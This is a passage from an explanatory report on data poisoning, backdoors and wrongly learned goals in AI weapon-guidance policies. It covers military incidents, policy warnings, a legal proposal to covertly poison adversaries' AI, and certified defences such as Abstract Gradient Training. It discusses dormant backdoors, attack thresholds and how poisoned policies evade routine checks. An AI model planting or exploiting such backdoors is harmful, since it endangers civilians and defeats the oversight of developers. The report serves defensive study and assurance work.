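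Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can lose nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may stop at such a policy when it only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. With $\alpha=0.01$, the average loss is at most 0.01, which a developer could easily attribute to imperfect training. If distinguishing levels then make up a share $\beta$ of the levels in use, the average loss in use can exceed $\beta C$, which is 0.45 for $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$.

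In experiments with three maze tasks, standard training on random levels produced the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two tasks and about 1% in the third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with training that concentrates on levels where the policy has high regret. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $z$ is the return it misses there,

$$G(\pi,z)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',z)-V(\pi,z),$$

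where $V$ is expected return. The aim is to minimise the worst case, $\min_\pi\max_z G(\pi,z)$. If a mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high in levels with the cheese elsewhere, so it trains on more of those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return for any mix of levels.

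Actual training methods only approximate this aim. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method worked at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used the exact best return for every level, which a developer would rarely know. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than standard training in the task with keys and chests.

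The proof assumes that training can include every relevant level and that the rewards in those levels are correct. Regret-based training could therefore correct the fictional vehicle's reliance on gravel, as long as the simulator sometimes puts the drum elsewhere. It could not select scenes with bollards if the simulator has none. If scenes in fog have false labels, it might even train the policy more strongly to pick the decoy, because picking the right target would count as a mistake.

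### A favourable test of a guidance policy

In *Terminal Adaptive Guidance for Autonomous Hypersonic Strike Weapons via Reinforcement Learning*, Gaudet and Furfaro (2021) tested a policy in simulation on target behaviour that was not in its training. They report that performance did not suffer, but give no separate figures for this test.

This result is compatible with goal misgeneralisation. The simulation supplied the target, so the policy only had to steer towards it, not choose between objects. Langosco and colleagues' agents could also still move through unfamiliar levels, but they went to the wrong place. A test of target choice would have to put several candidate objects in each scene and break the regularities found in the training scenes.

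### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

A system can misclassify targets without using machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which classified targets by programmed criteria, shot down two friendly aircraft.

A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were very broad because they reflected the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and its transponder did not reply, probably because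 of a power failure. The inquiry board considered that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to trust the system and to recognise generic threats, but their training had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

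The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both losses and found that the Patriot's software and operating rules seemed a poor match for the war. Largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 allied flights. The identification signal performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Crew training was also biased toward missiles. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

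Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500. At that rate, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have a 95% chance of passing without a shoot-down, even if it reproduced wartime conditions exactly. A test under easier conditions would be even less informative.

### When greater capability does more harm

After the Patriot losses, investigators could read the classification criteria and see which were too broad. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, cites these losses and argues that neural networks are harder to check because engineers cannot trace their decisions through explicit rules. It also argues that improving a system can make a wrongly learned goal more harmful, because a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things may only get better at finding them.

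*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how biased ratings could mislead an agent that plans ahead. One part of the agent predicts the results of actions, and another rates those results. If the ratings favor the wrong result, better predictions help the agent reach it.

Suppose the fictional vehicle picks the wrong object in 3% of scenes and reaches whatever it steers towards 60% of the time. It then reaches a wrong object in 1.8% of scenes and the right one in 58.2%. If better steering raises the 60% to 99%, these figures become about 3% and 96%. Harm and benefit both grow by 65%. CNAS's argument therefore holds for the amount of harm, but the share of arrivals that are at a wrong object stays at 3%. The argument also depends on what improves, because training on scenes that teach the vehicle to tell the drum from gravel would reduce the number of wrong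 choices.

CNAS adds that an unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, while one with the wrong goal is more likely to keep pursuing it. In the walking task described earlier, the poisoned policy mostly recovered when its errors were far enough apart. A vehicle that has learned to seek gravel would instead keep driving toward it. CNAS offers no experiment on targeting, and most of its evidence concerns language models, so the maze and CoinRun results support this part of its argument better.

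### Errors compared with attacks

Nobody selects design errors for being hard to notice, so ordinary checks often find them. If 3% of labels are wrong, a check of 100 random labels includes at least one wrong label with probability $1-0.97^{100}\approx 95\%$. If an intruder has planted 50 false scenarios among 100,000, a check of 100 random scenarios includes at least one of them with probability of about 5%, and the checker still has to recognise it as false.

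Errors can also stay hidden by accident, because training and test data often come from the same source. Annotators who confuse two objects in fog will probably confuse them in the test set too, and a simulator that doesn't include bollards will leave them out of both sets. Checking labels cannot reveal that bollards are missing, since every label in the simulated scenes is correct. A developer needs test scenes from a different source, preferably from people who did not build the training set.

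An error may also affect far more scenarios than an attack. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the coin was in the same place in every training level. Adding more scenes from the same source does not help, because a million scenes with the drum on gravel contain no more information about a drum on grass than a thousand do. If the proportions from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes applied here, a set of 100,000 scenes would need between 1,000 and 10,000 that break the pattern.

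CNAS notes that many of the same tools can detect accidental and deliberate faults, and that a compromised model may behave much like one that learned the wrong goal by accident. A developer can repair a design error by adding the missing class and retraining from scratch, but retraining may not fix poisoning, because an intruder who still has access can plant new false scenarios in the next run. Continuing to train the old policy is a less reliable way to repair an error, since Brown and Young's agents kept some of their first preferences through a second stage of training.

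## What military and government records show

As of early October 2026, no government, manufacturer or investigator appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone poisoned the training data of a weapon in service. The public record consists of official warnings, experiments on other kinds of systems, and a few accounts of military software that failed for reasons other than poisoning.

### How much the missing case proves

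The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. States classify weapon failures, and an intruder has little reason to announce a success. The victim may not know that its policy was poisoned. To confirm poisoning, an investigator would need the original training data and the parameter file, and ideally a clean policy for comparison. English-language documents are also unlikely to include a case confirmed by Russian or Chinese investigators, for example.

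Suppose each real incident had a 5% chance of becoming public with proof. The probability that none did would be $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$ for ten incidents and about 0.6% for a hundred. The 5% is invented, but with any figure of that size, the lack of proven public cases is evidence against widespread poisoning but little evidence against a handful of cases.

The military failures that became public in 2026 had causes other than poisoning. In the spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly claimed that it carried material for nuclear weapons. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, which relays CNN's reporting, traces the claim to a chatbot. According to Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, the chatbot invented the cargo while summarising real data, and an analyst, without checking the result,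 used AI again to turn it into a standard briefing.

Business Today also relays a Bloomberg report on a US missile strike that killed more than 150 civilians at a school in Minab, Iran. Years earlier, an analyst had recorded that the former naval building was now a school, but in a tool not connected to the main target database. The data was false when it was used, so a policy trained on flawless scenarios would have made the same mistake given the same database entry.

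Some commentators still use such events as evidence of a threat to data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* cites the ship to illustrate the risk of mixing military and open sources, and predicts that adversaries will attack the data behind military decision aids. That may be right, but nobody has reported that an adversary planted anything in the ship case. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a trade-press article that promotes a conference panel, goes further and states that adversaries are actively seeking ways to compromise defence AI. Its evidence is the experiment with 250 false documents, some tricks played on commercial chatbots, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that popular chatbots have cited. Of these, only the Pravda network is an operation by a real adversary, and it spreads political text.

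### Warnings from scenarios, interviews and published research

The most recent official warning comes from RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study for the British Foreign Office published on 29 September 2026. The European branch of RAND, a US research organisation, examined how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability, meaning the conditions that keep rival states from going to war unintentionally. RAND's project summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, bases the findings on five scenarios, which can show that a chain of events makes sense but not how probable it is.

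One finding is that people may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, which could lead to miscalculation. If the fictional vehicle hit the wrong object during a crisis, the cause could be a labelling error, a planted scenario or a deception at the scene. A government might have hours to respond, while its engineers would need weeks to search the training data. This inference seems sound because the earlier experiments could separate these causes only by comparing a poisoned policy with a clean one.

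RAND also concludes that attackers may have an advantage over defenders in attacks on AI, and that the mere perception of vulnerability weakens a country's credibility with allies and adversaries. If so, a rival might benefit from falsely claiming to have poisoned a system, without doing any technical work. RAND's recommendations include reviews after serious incidents, fallback options for when a system becomes unreliable, and communication channels with adversaries, none of which depends on knowing how often poisoning happens.

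*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* draws on expert interviews, a closed workshop and scenario exercises. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, worked on it with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It found that military AI introduces no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, although the consequences may be greater once forces depend on AI. This is plainly right for stolen passwords and tampered software libraries. It fits less well when an adversary stages a scene for the vehicle's camera and honest annotators label it correctly, because the adversary doesn't need to break into any system.

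There is also older evidence that laboratory attacks can be impractical in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI and judged many infeasible, because the attacker would have to know too much and would lack a practical way to deliver the attack. These attacks deceive a trained system, so the result doesn't carry over directly to poisoning. Still, some poisoning attacks also depend on detailed knowledge of the target. The one by Foley and colleagues failed completely when the attacker couldn't read the victim's parameters.

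Hershkovitz (2026) makes the broadest claims about poisoning in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) that the country's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported. He calls poisoning a practical method and "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". His four main cases are the Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and of the image collection LAION, the Pravda network, and a 2018 research demonstration in which false data misled a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. These cases support his claim for systems that learn from the open web or from their users, but none involves a weapon, so extending the claim to weapons is an inference.

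Hershkovitz is particularly concerned with dormant poisoning, which stays inactive until a condition occurs that is absent in peacetime. The failure would then look like normal deterioration of the model, and defenders could not deter an attack they did not know about. The simulated backdoors described earlier show that policies can behave this way, but nobody has shown that a backdoor survives years of updates to a weapon. Much of the specific evidence Hershkovitz cites for dormancy concerns language models, where Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade with further clean training. He also argues that dormant poisoning would skew planning long before any visible failure. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that routine evaluation would detect nothing, because a truly dormant backdoor does not affect ordinary outputs.

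The memorandum also describes a fleet of vehicles that keeps learning from its own sensors. A few compromised vehicles could upload false records and bias the navigation model that the whole fleet shares. If 1,000 vehicles contributed equally, ten compromised ones would supply 1% of the new scenarios, well above the shares that were enough in most of the simulated attacks. The attackers would have to control those vehicles or their reports.

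Tests on actual military systems would be better evidence than any of this. DARPA, the US defence research agency, created the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. The team is meant to assess AI-enabled battlefield vehicles under realistic conditions, and data poisoning is among the threats the programme considers. The TrojAI programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, instead looked for backdoors in finished networks. SABER's existence shows that DARPA takes the threat seriously enough to pay for tests, but not that a fielded system has failed one. DARPA does not appear to have published results for any particular weapon.

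### The limits of data-security guidance

Official advice on preventing poisoning is more specific than the warnings about it. NSA and its partners released joint guidance in May 2025, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommended it at the time to defence contractors and owners of national security systems, among others. They are not required to follow the guidance.

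The guidance draws on 2023 tests of data from the web. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, so someone who acquires a listed site after the list is published can decide what later users download. According to NSA, gaining control of enough of a collection to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. Another analysis estimated that malicious editors could get false material into as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing their changes to the site's public snapshots. Outsiders can thus place data in public collections cheaply, but these figures are not evidence that the data would redirect a guidance policy.

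Most of the recommended safeguards establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does. A digital signature shows who approved a version. The NSA recommends both, along with a log of changes that nobody can rewrite. For the fictional vehicle, these measures would expose an employee who altered a stored scene, but not a supplier who staged the scene before recording it, because the false recording would carry a valid signature and a matching hash.

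The agencies acknowledge that such metadata cannot establish whether content is true, and they call filtering very large data sets a "best-effort endeavor". They also advise buyers to demand formal certification that a data set or model contains no known compromised data. This assurance is limited to what the supplier has noticed, while a mathematical certificate covers up to a stated number of false scenarios even if nobody has noticed them.

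When there are few poisoned examples, NSA suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber them. This advice looks doubtful because larger amounts of clean text did not protect against poisoning in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

The other concerns drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. The agencies advise that slow deterioration is more likely to be drift and that abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This rule can miss attacks, because a patient attacker can add false data slowly, as in the early experiment on network traffic, and a backdoor changes nothing measurable until its trigger appears. The rule can also mistake drift for an attack. The agencies list a switch from miles to kilometres in incoming data as one cause of drift, and that would change the numbers overnight.

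### Targeting software trained on scraped combat footage

A developer of targeting software may know little about its training data, as one recent case shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of the company's language model, Claude. The company had banned several users, including developers in Russia, probably freelancers, who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. They trained an image classifier on combat footage scraped from the war in Ukraine and divided its target classes into "enemy" and "friendly". The design allowed the drones to select targets, including people, and attack without human approval.

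The account is based on what Anthropic could observe of the developers' work with Claude. It describes simulation and tests on real electronic components, but reports no use in combat. Anthropic judged that the group was not a Russian state entity and could not verify the group's claims of government funding. The account does not report that any of the footage was false. The case is therefore evidence that false footage could enter a training set, but not that anyone has carried out such an attack.

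Nobody outside the group seems to know where the footage came from. In *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone*, a commentary for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, the researcher John Heckman lists soldiers' Telegram channels, compilations of drone strikes and archives built by journalists as possible sources. Different people decide what goes into each. If a scraper takes from all of them, any of those people can contribute a training scenario, knowingly or not.

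Honest mistakes could enter the training data in the same way. Both armies use vehicles of Soviet design and have captured equipment from each other, so an annotator working from a blurred clip could easily put a vehicle in the wrong class. People also choose which clips to post. If most show successful strikes on vehicles in open fields, a classifier may learn to associate targets with fields, much as the fictional vehicle learned to associate drums with gravel.

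Modern video collections are too large for people to check entirely by eye. According to CNA, Ukraine's video system, OCHI, has gathered more than 2 million hours of footage since 2022, and the US company Enabled Intelligence says it packaged over half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video for military AI training. A person who watched 2,000 hours a year would need over 1,000 years for the first collection and over 250 for the second. A developer would have to record each clip's origin when the clip arrives, because reconstructing that origin later may be impossible.

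How much an outsider could achieve through this route depends on whether the number or the proportion of false items matters, which is not yet known. In the driving experiment by Kalra and colleagues, the attacker altered 2.31% of the data. The same share of 2 million hours of video would be 46,200 hours, which few outsiders could supply. If a few hundred false clips were enough however large the dataset, as with the language models, one person could post them.

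Anthropic also reports that hackers it links to Russian espionage broke into a supplier, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how it was built. Anthropic does not report any tampering, but the theft matters for a threat model because it moves a real attacker closer to white-box knowledge. It also shows that intruders can reach such suppliers, although being able to copy files does not mean they could change them unnoticed.

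### Would poisoning an opponent's weapon be lawful?

Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, proposes in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States covertly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia in peacetime. The Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy published the article in *Articles of War*. The operations would be conducted under the US law on covert action, which requires a decision by the president and notice to Congress.

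The law of armed conflict generally does not bind states before a conflict begins, but Conti would apply three of its principles as a matter of policy. Distinction would confine the operations to military systems such as reconnaissance and targeting. Proportionality forbids attacks that can be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, so planners would make the false behaviour appear only in clearly defined military situations. Necessity would require a concrete advantage. Here Conti says only that poisoning may raise the statistical likelihood of misidentification, and he rejects the claim that it will ensure it.

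Conti also concedes that an adversary might keep using a corrupted system and blame the United States for any civilians it killed. American systems would be exposed to the same method, particularly because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He infers that poisoning is cheap and effective, but reports no test or operation against a weapon.

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the main legal problem is the delay between the poisoning and the harm. He considers the law fairly well suited to poisoning during a war, because an operation that can reasonably be expected to cause injury or damage may count as an attack even if the effect comes later. But most poisoning would happen before a war, and the later harm does not bring the earlier act under the law of armed conflict.

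White adds that poisoned data rarely stays in one military system, because civilian and military developers share and reuse it. He suggests turning to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 under which the principles of humanity still protect people where treaties do not. Lawyers usually confine the clause to armed conflict, and White wants to examine whether it could apply before a conflict begins. Relevant factors would include whether the harm was foreseeable, how essential the affected systems are to civilians, and whether anyone can reverse or control the effect. He accepts that the clause would supply no detailed rules and would not solve the problem of identifying the attacker.

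The two lawyers agree that the law of armed conflict leaves peacetime poisoning largely unregulated. Whether voluntary restraint is enough depends on how well a poisoner can control the result. The simulated backdoors give Conti some support, since many poisoned policies behaved almost normally without the cue. But the success of SleeperNets depended heavily on its settings, which a covert operator could not tune on the opponent's real system.

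Poisoning a guidance policy purely to protect a military object can also endanger civilians, because the policy may choose another target instead. Suppose the fictional vehicle steers towards the object with the highest score, and scores a military lorry at 2.0, a civilian lorry at 1.7 and a shed at 0.4. If the military lorry's owner poisons the policy so that this lorry scores only 1.5, the vehicle steers towards the civilian lorry. It would hit nothing if its designers had programmed it to abort whenever no score reached 1.8, but the poisoner may not know whether they did. Restricting the false behaviour to military situations does not remove the danger, because civilians may be present in those situations.

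White's claim that poisoning is often impossible to undo may be too strong. A developer who still has clean scenarios and trustworthy software can train a new policy from scratch. But it is hard to know which scenarios are clean, and a shared data set may already have reached developers who never hear of the poisoning.

### What a weapons review could ask about training data

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies even in peacetime. It requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its defence department's own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. It is debatable whether poisoning training data counts as a means or method of warfare, but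 if it does, a party that developed the technique would have to review it. That would narrow the gap White describes without closing it, since each state conducts its own review and few publish the results.

Training data matters when reviewing a learned guidance policy because a weapon must be capable of being directed at a specific military objective. Article 36 doesn't mention data or prescribe any test, but reviewers could still ask where each training scenario came from and who could change it. Suppose the developer of the fictional vehicle has 100,000 scenarios and cannot trace 8,000 of them. A proof that tolerates 50 false scenarios would give little assurance unless there were another reason to believe that no more than 50 of the 8,000 were false. That limit comes from the threat model, and provenance records are one of the few ways to justify it.

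Reviewers could also ask whether the test scenes came from people who did not build the training set. The tests should include scenes with no lawful target, to see whether the policy abstains or selects the highest-scoring civilian object. Reviewers would need to know what happened to scenarios that failed a check, because deleting a suspicious clip does not reveal how many similar ones passed.

Retraining is harder to fit into such a review. A legal opinion on one parameter file does not automatically cover the next, and a hash can show only that the file has changed. If the vehicle learned from new field recordings every month, reviewers would have to either examine twelve versions a year or approve the training procedure once, together with limits on the new data and a proof that no data within those limits could produce an unacceptable policy.

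## Proofs that bound the learned parameters

Reviewers can approve a training procedure in advance only if someone proves a property of every policy it could produce. One way is to calculate the range of values that false scenarios could give each learned parameter. If the policy picks the right target for all values within those ranges, no attack that the threat model allows can change that choice.

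### A certificate for the 1,000 scenarios

The learner that averages 1,000 contributions is a simple example of the method. Honest data give it the parameters $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0)$, and the training code keeps every entry of a contribution between $-1$ and $1$. Replacing one scenario therefore changes each entry of its contribution by at most 2, and each parameter by at most $2/1000$. If false scenarios replace at most $k$ honest ones, every parameter stays within $2k/1000$ of its honest value.

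In a scene without the mark, the margin is $\theta_1-\theta_2=0.4$. At worst the first parameter falls by $0.002k$ and the second rises by as much, which leaves at least

$$0.4-0.004\,k .$$

This is positive for $k$ up to 99. If the decoy carries the mark, the third parameter adds to its score, and the margin is at least $0.4-0.006k$, which is positive for $k$ up to 66.

The attacks on this learner needed 167 and 118 replacements. With 120 false scenarios, the vehicle would still pick the right target in the plain scene, but this proof cannot show it. A method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. The bound above is sound but incomplete, because it allows for changes that no attacker could make. It allows a drop of 0.002 in the first parameter per replacement, but changing an honest entry of 0.6 to $-1$, the lowest possible value,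 lowers the average by only 0.0016.

A developer can tighten the proof by using the actual contributions. One replacement lowers the first parameter by at most 0.0016, raises the second by at most 0.0008 and raises the third by at most 0.001. The two margins are then at least $0.4-0.0024k$ and $0.4-0.0034k$, so the certificate covers up to 166 false scenarios for the first and 117 for the second. The attacks need 167 and 118, so no certificate for this learner could cover more. For neural networks, the gap between the number a proof covers and the number the best known attack needs is usually much larger.

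### From data sets to parameters

In 2024, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, extended this reasoning to any model that learns by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. They define valid parameter bounds as a lower value $\theta^L$ and an upper value $\theta^U$ for each parameter such that

$$\theta^L\ \le\ T(D')\ \le\ \theta^U\qquad\text{for all }D'\in\mathcal B_k(D),$$

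where the inequality applies to each parameter separately. Together the intervals form a box that contains the whole reachable set $\Theta_k(D)$. The box may also contain values that no training run could produce. These extra values weaken the guarantee, but they cannot make it false.

Now let $J(\theta)$ measure how badly a policy with parameters $\theta$ behaves, by whatever standard the developer chooses. The central theorem is

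$$\max_{D'\in\mathcal B_k(D)} J\big(T(D')\big)\ \le\ \max_{\theta\in[\theta^L,\,\theta^U]} J(\theta).$$

The inequality holds because training on the worst data set on the left side gives some parameters $\theta^\circ$, which lie in the box by definition. The maximum over the box is therefore at least $J(\theta^\circ)$.

For the fictional vehicle, $J$ could be the amount by which the best wrong object outscores the right target $i^*$ in a scene $x$:

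$$J(\theta)=\max_{i\ne i^*}s_\theta(x,i)-s_\theta(x,i^*).$$

If the right-hand side of the theorem is negative, the policy picks the correct target for every parameter value in the box, and so after every allowed attack. Checking the box is far easier than checking each attack. There are about $10^{185}$ ways to choose which 50 of 100,000 scenarios to replace, even before counting the possible replacements. The box is described by only two numbers per parameter, and simple arithmetic can bound the scores over all of it at once. The theorem also covers an attacker who watches the training run and adapts to it.

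### How Abstract Gradient Training finds the box

In gradient descent, the computer takes a batch of $b$ scenarios and works out, for each scenario $i$, how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. These numbers are the scenario's gradient, $\delta^{(i)}$. It then shifts the parameters against the average gradient,

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\frac{\alpha}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\delta^{(i)},$$

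where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Sosnin and colleagues call their method Abstract Gradient Training. It carries out the same steps, but alongside each parameter's ordinary value it keeps an interval for all the values that poisoned data could have produced.

The interval starts with zero width, because no scenario has influenced the initial parameters yet.

The method then bounds the gradient for each scenario in the batch by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. For instance, multiplying a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 by a signal between 1 and 2 gives a result between 0.4 and 1.2. Applying the same arithmetic backwards through the network gives lower and upper bounds on the gradient for each parameter. The method does this once for the scenario as recorded, which gives $\delta_L^{(i)}$ and $\delta_U^{(i)}$. These can already differ because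 earlier batches may have contained false scenarios. It repeats the calculation assuming that this scenario is false too, which gives the wider bounds $\tilde\delta_L^{(i)}$ and $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}$. In the simplest threat model, a false scenario may differ from the recorded one by at most $\varepsilon$ in each input value and $\nu$ in its label.

At most $k$ of the scenarios in the batch are false, so for each parameter the method looks for the $k$ that could do the most damage. Write $\mathrm{top}_k$ for the sum of the $k$ largest numbers in a list. The average gradient is then at most

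$$\Delta^U=\frac1b\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b}\delta_U^{(i)}+\mathrm{top}_k\big\{\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}-\delta_U^{(i)}\big\}\right),$$

and the lower bound $\Delta^L$ follows in the same way from the lower gradients and the $k$ most negative differences.

Finally the interval moves:

$$\theta^L\leftarrow\theta^L-\alpha\,\Delta^U,\qquad \theta^U\leftarrow\theta^U-\alpha\,\Delta^L .$$

The bounds cross over because a larger gradient pushes a parameter further down.

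Take an invented batch of four scenarios, at most one of them false, and a single parameter that starts at 1.

| Scenario | Gradient as recorded | Lowest if false | Highest if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recorded gradients sum to 0.4. Falsifying B could add 0.5, and falsifying C could subtract 0.4, so the average gradient lies between 0 and 0.225. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter ends the step between 0.9775 and 1; with honest data it would end at 0.99. The next batch starts from the whole interval. Each step turns a valid interval into another valid one, so the final box is also valid.

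### Why arbitrary scenarios require clipping

The limits $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ suit an attacker who alters existing recordings. They may not apply to an attacker who adds invented scenarios, so a single scenario can have a gradient of any size. If a policy predicts a number and its loss is the squared error, a label of one million produces a gradient in the millions. One such scenario could move a parameter anywhere, so no finite interval would be valid.

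Sosnin and colleagues solve this by clipping. Before averaging, the training code cuts every entry of every scenario's gradient to the range from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$. The worst that $k$ arbitrary replacements can do to the upper bound is to remove the $k$ smallest gradients and put $\kappa$ in their place:

$$\Delta^U=\frac1b\Big(\mathrm{top}_{b-k}\big\{\delta_U^{(i)}\big\}+k\kappa\Big).$$

The lower bound replaces each of the $k$ largest gradients with $-\kappa$. In the averaging example, the limit on entries corresponds to $\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$ and $b=1000$, the formula reproduces the tight bounds of 166 and 117.

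Clipping changes what the policy learns, so a certificate of this kind applies only if the developer clips during training. Clipping also reduces the influence of honest scenarios with large gradients, which may be the unusual ones the policy most needs to learn from, such as the few scenes in fog.

### Four experiments

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The networks were small or, in two cases, already trained except for their last layers.

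| Task | What the attacker could change | Batch size | Passes through the data | Seconds per step with the proof (without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power use | Inputs and labels, within limits | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 (0.12) |
| Retinal images | Inputs, labels or both, in one new class | 6,000 | 2 | 0.96 (0.10) |
| Handwritten digits | Labels | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 (1.1) |
| Steering angle | Labels, within limits | 10,000 | 2 | 53 (42) |

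They describe the extra running time as typically less than double, but their figures are slightly above double for household power and almost ten times for the retinal images. Even that is practical.

The household task gave the most encouraging results. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons learned to predict electricity use from about two million records. The proof bounded its average squared error on test data. This bound remained informative even when all 10,000 records in a batch could be false, because the attacker could change each record only within set limits. With 100 false records per batch and inputs that could shift by 0.01, wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. Larger batches tightened the bounds by diluting the false records. A higher learning rate sped up training but also made the bounds loosen faster.

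The retinal task is closer to retraining a guidance policy on new recordings. A network had learned to separate healthy from diseased eyes without seeing the rarest disease, drusen. It was then trained on images of drusen, some of which an attacker could falsify. Each batch of 6,000 images contained 3,000 new ones. If the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch were false, a fifth of the new images. (An appendix says new images made up 30% of each batch, in which case 600 would be a third of them.) If the attacker could change only the images, altering about 500 of them by more than 0.02 was enough to bring the guaranteed accuracy below the original network's accuracy. Beyond that point, a developer who cares only about the guarantee would do better not to retrain.

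For arbitrary changes to images and labels, Sosnin and colleagues report that a larger clipping limit $\kappa$ raised guaranteed accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy. The formula above suggests the opposite, since a larger $\kappa$ gives each false image more influence, so this may be a wording error.

The retinal task also included backdoors, for which the proof has to cover every parameter value in the box and every version of a test image that a trigger could produce. Sosnin and colleagues allowed triggers that change each input value slightly. Changes of 0.009 brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50% even without poisoning, so most of the weakness came from the network's ordinary sensitivity to altered images. A physical mark on an object would change some pixels far more than that. The certificate for the marked decoy in the averaging example avoided this problem only because the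 mark was known in advance.

In the digit task, the network had to recognise handwritten digits from 32 summary features per image, and the attacker could flip labels. Each batch contained all 60,000 images, so training took only three updates. The method did better than randomised smoothing, another certified defence, only when few labels were false. The version of smoothing used in the comparison works only for linear models. The method never did better than partition voting, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Voting needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for the parameter bounds. A developer of a guidance policy could easily wait 20 hours, so speed alone is a weak argument for the bounds. Another advantage is that they apply to the network the developer wants to use, rather than to 3,000 voting models.

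The steering task used PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it on five driving videos, then retrained its last layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, where some recorded angles could be false. The retraining improved its predictions for the new video. The guaranteed error grew with the number of false angles, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each angle could deviate. In their illustrated example, 300 angles per batch could be wrong by up to 0.01.

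Of the four tasks, this one is closest to the fictional vehicle's, since the network imitates recorded steering. The threat model is much milder, though, because it considers label changes of only 0.01, while an annotator who marks the wrong object changes the answer completely. Choosing one object out of several is also more like recognising digits than predicting an angle, and Sosnin and colleagues found the bounds weaker for choices among many classes, because intervals are a poor fit for the usual loss function.

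### Why the bounds loosen

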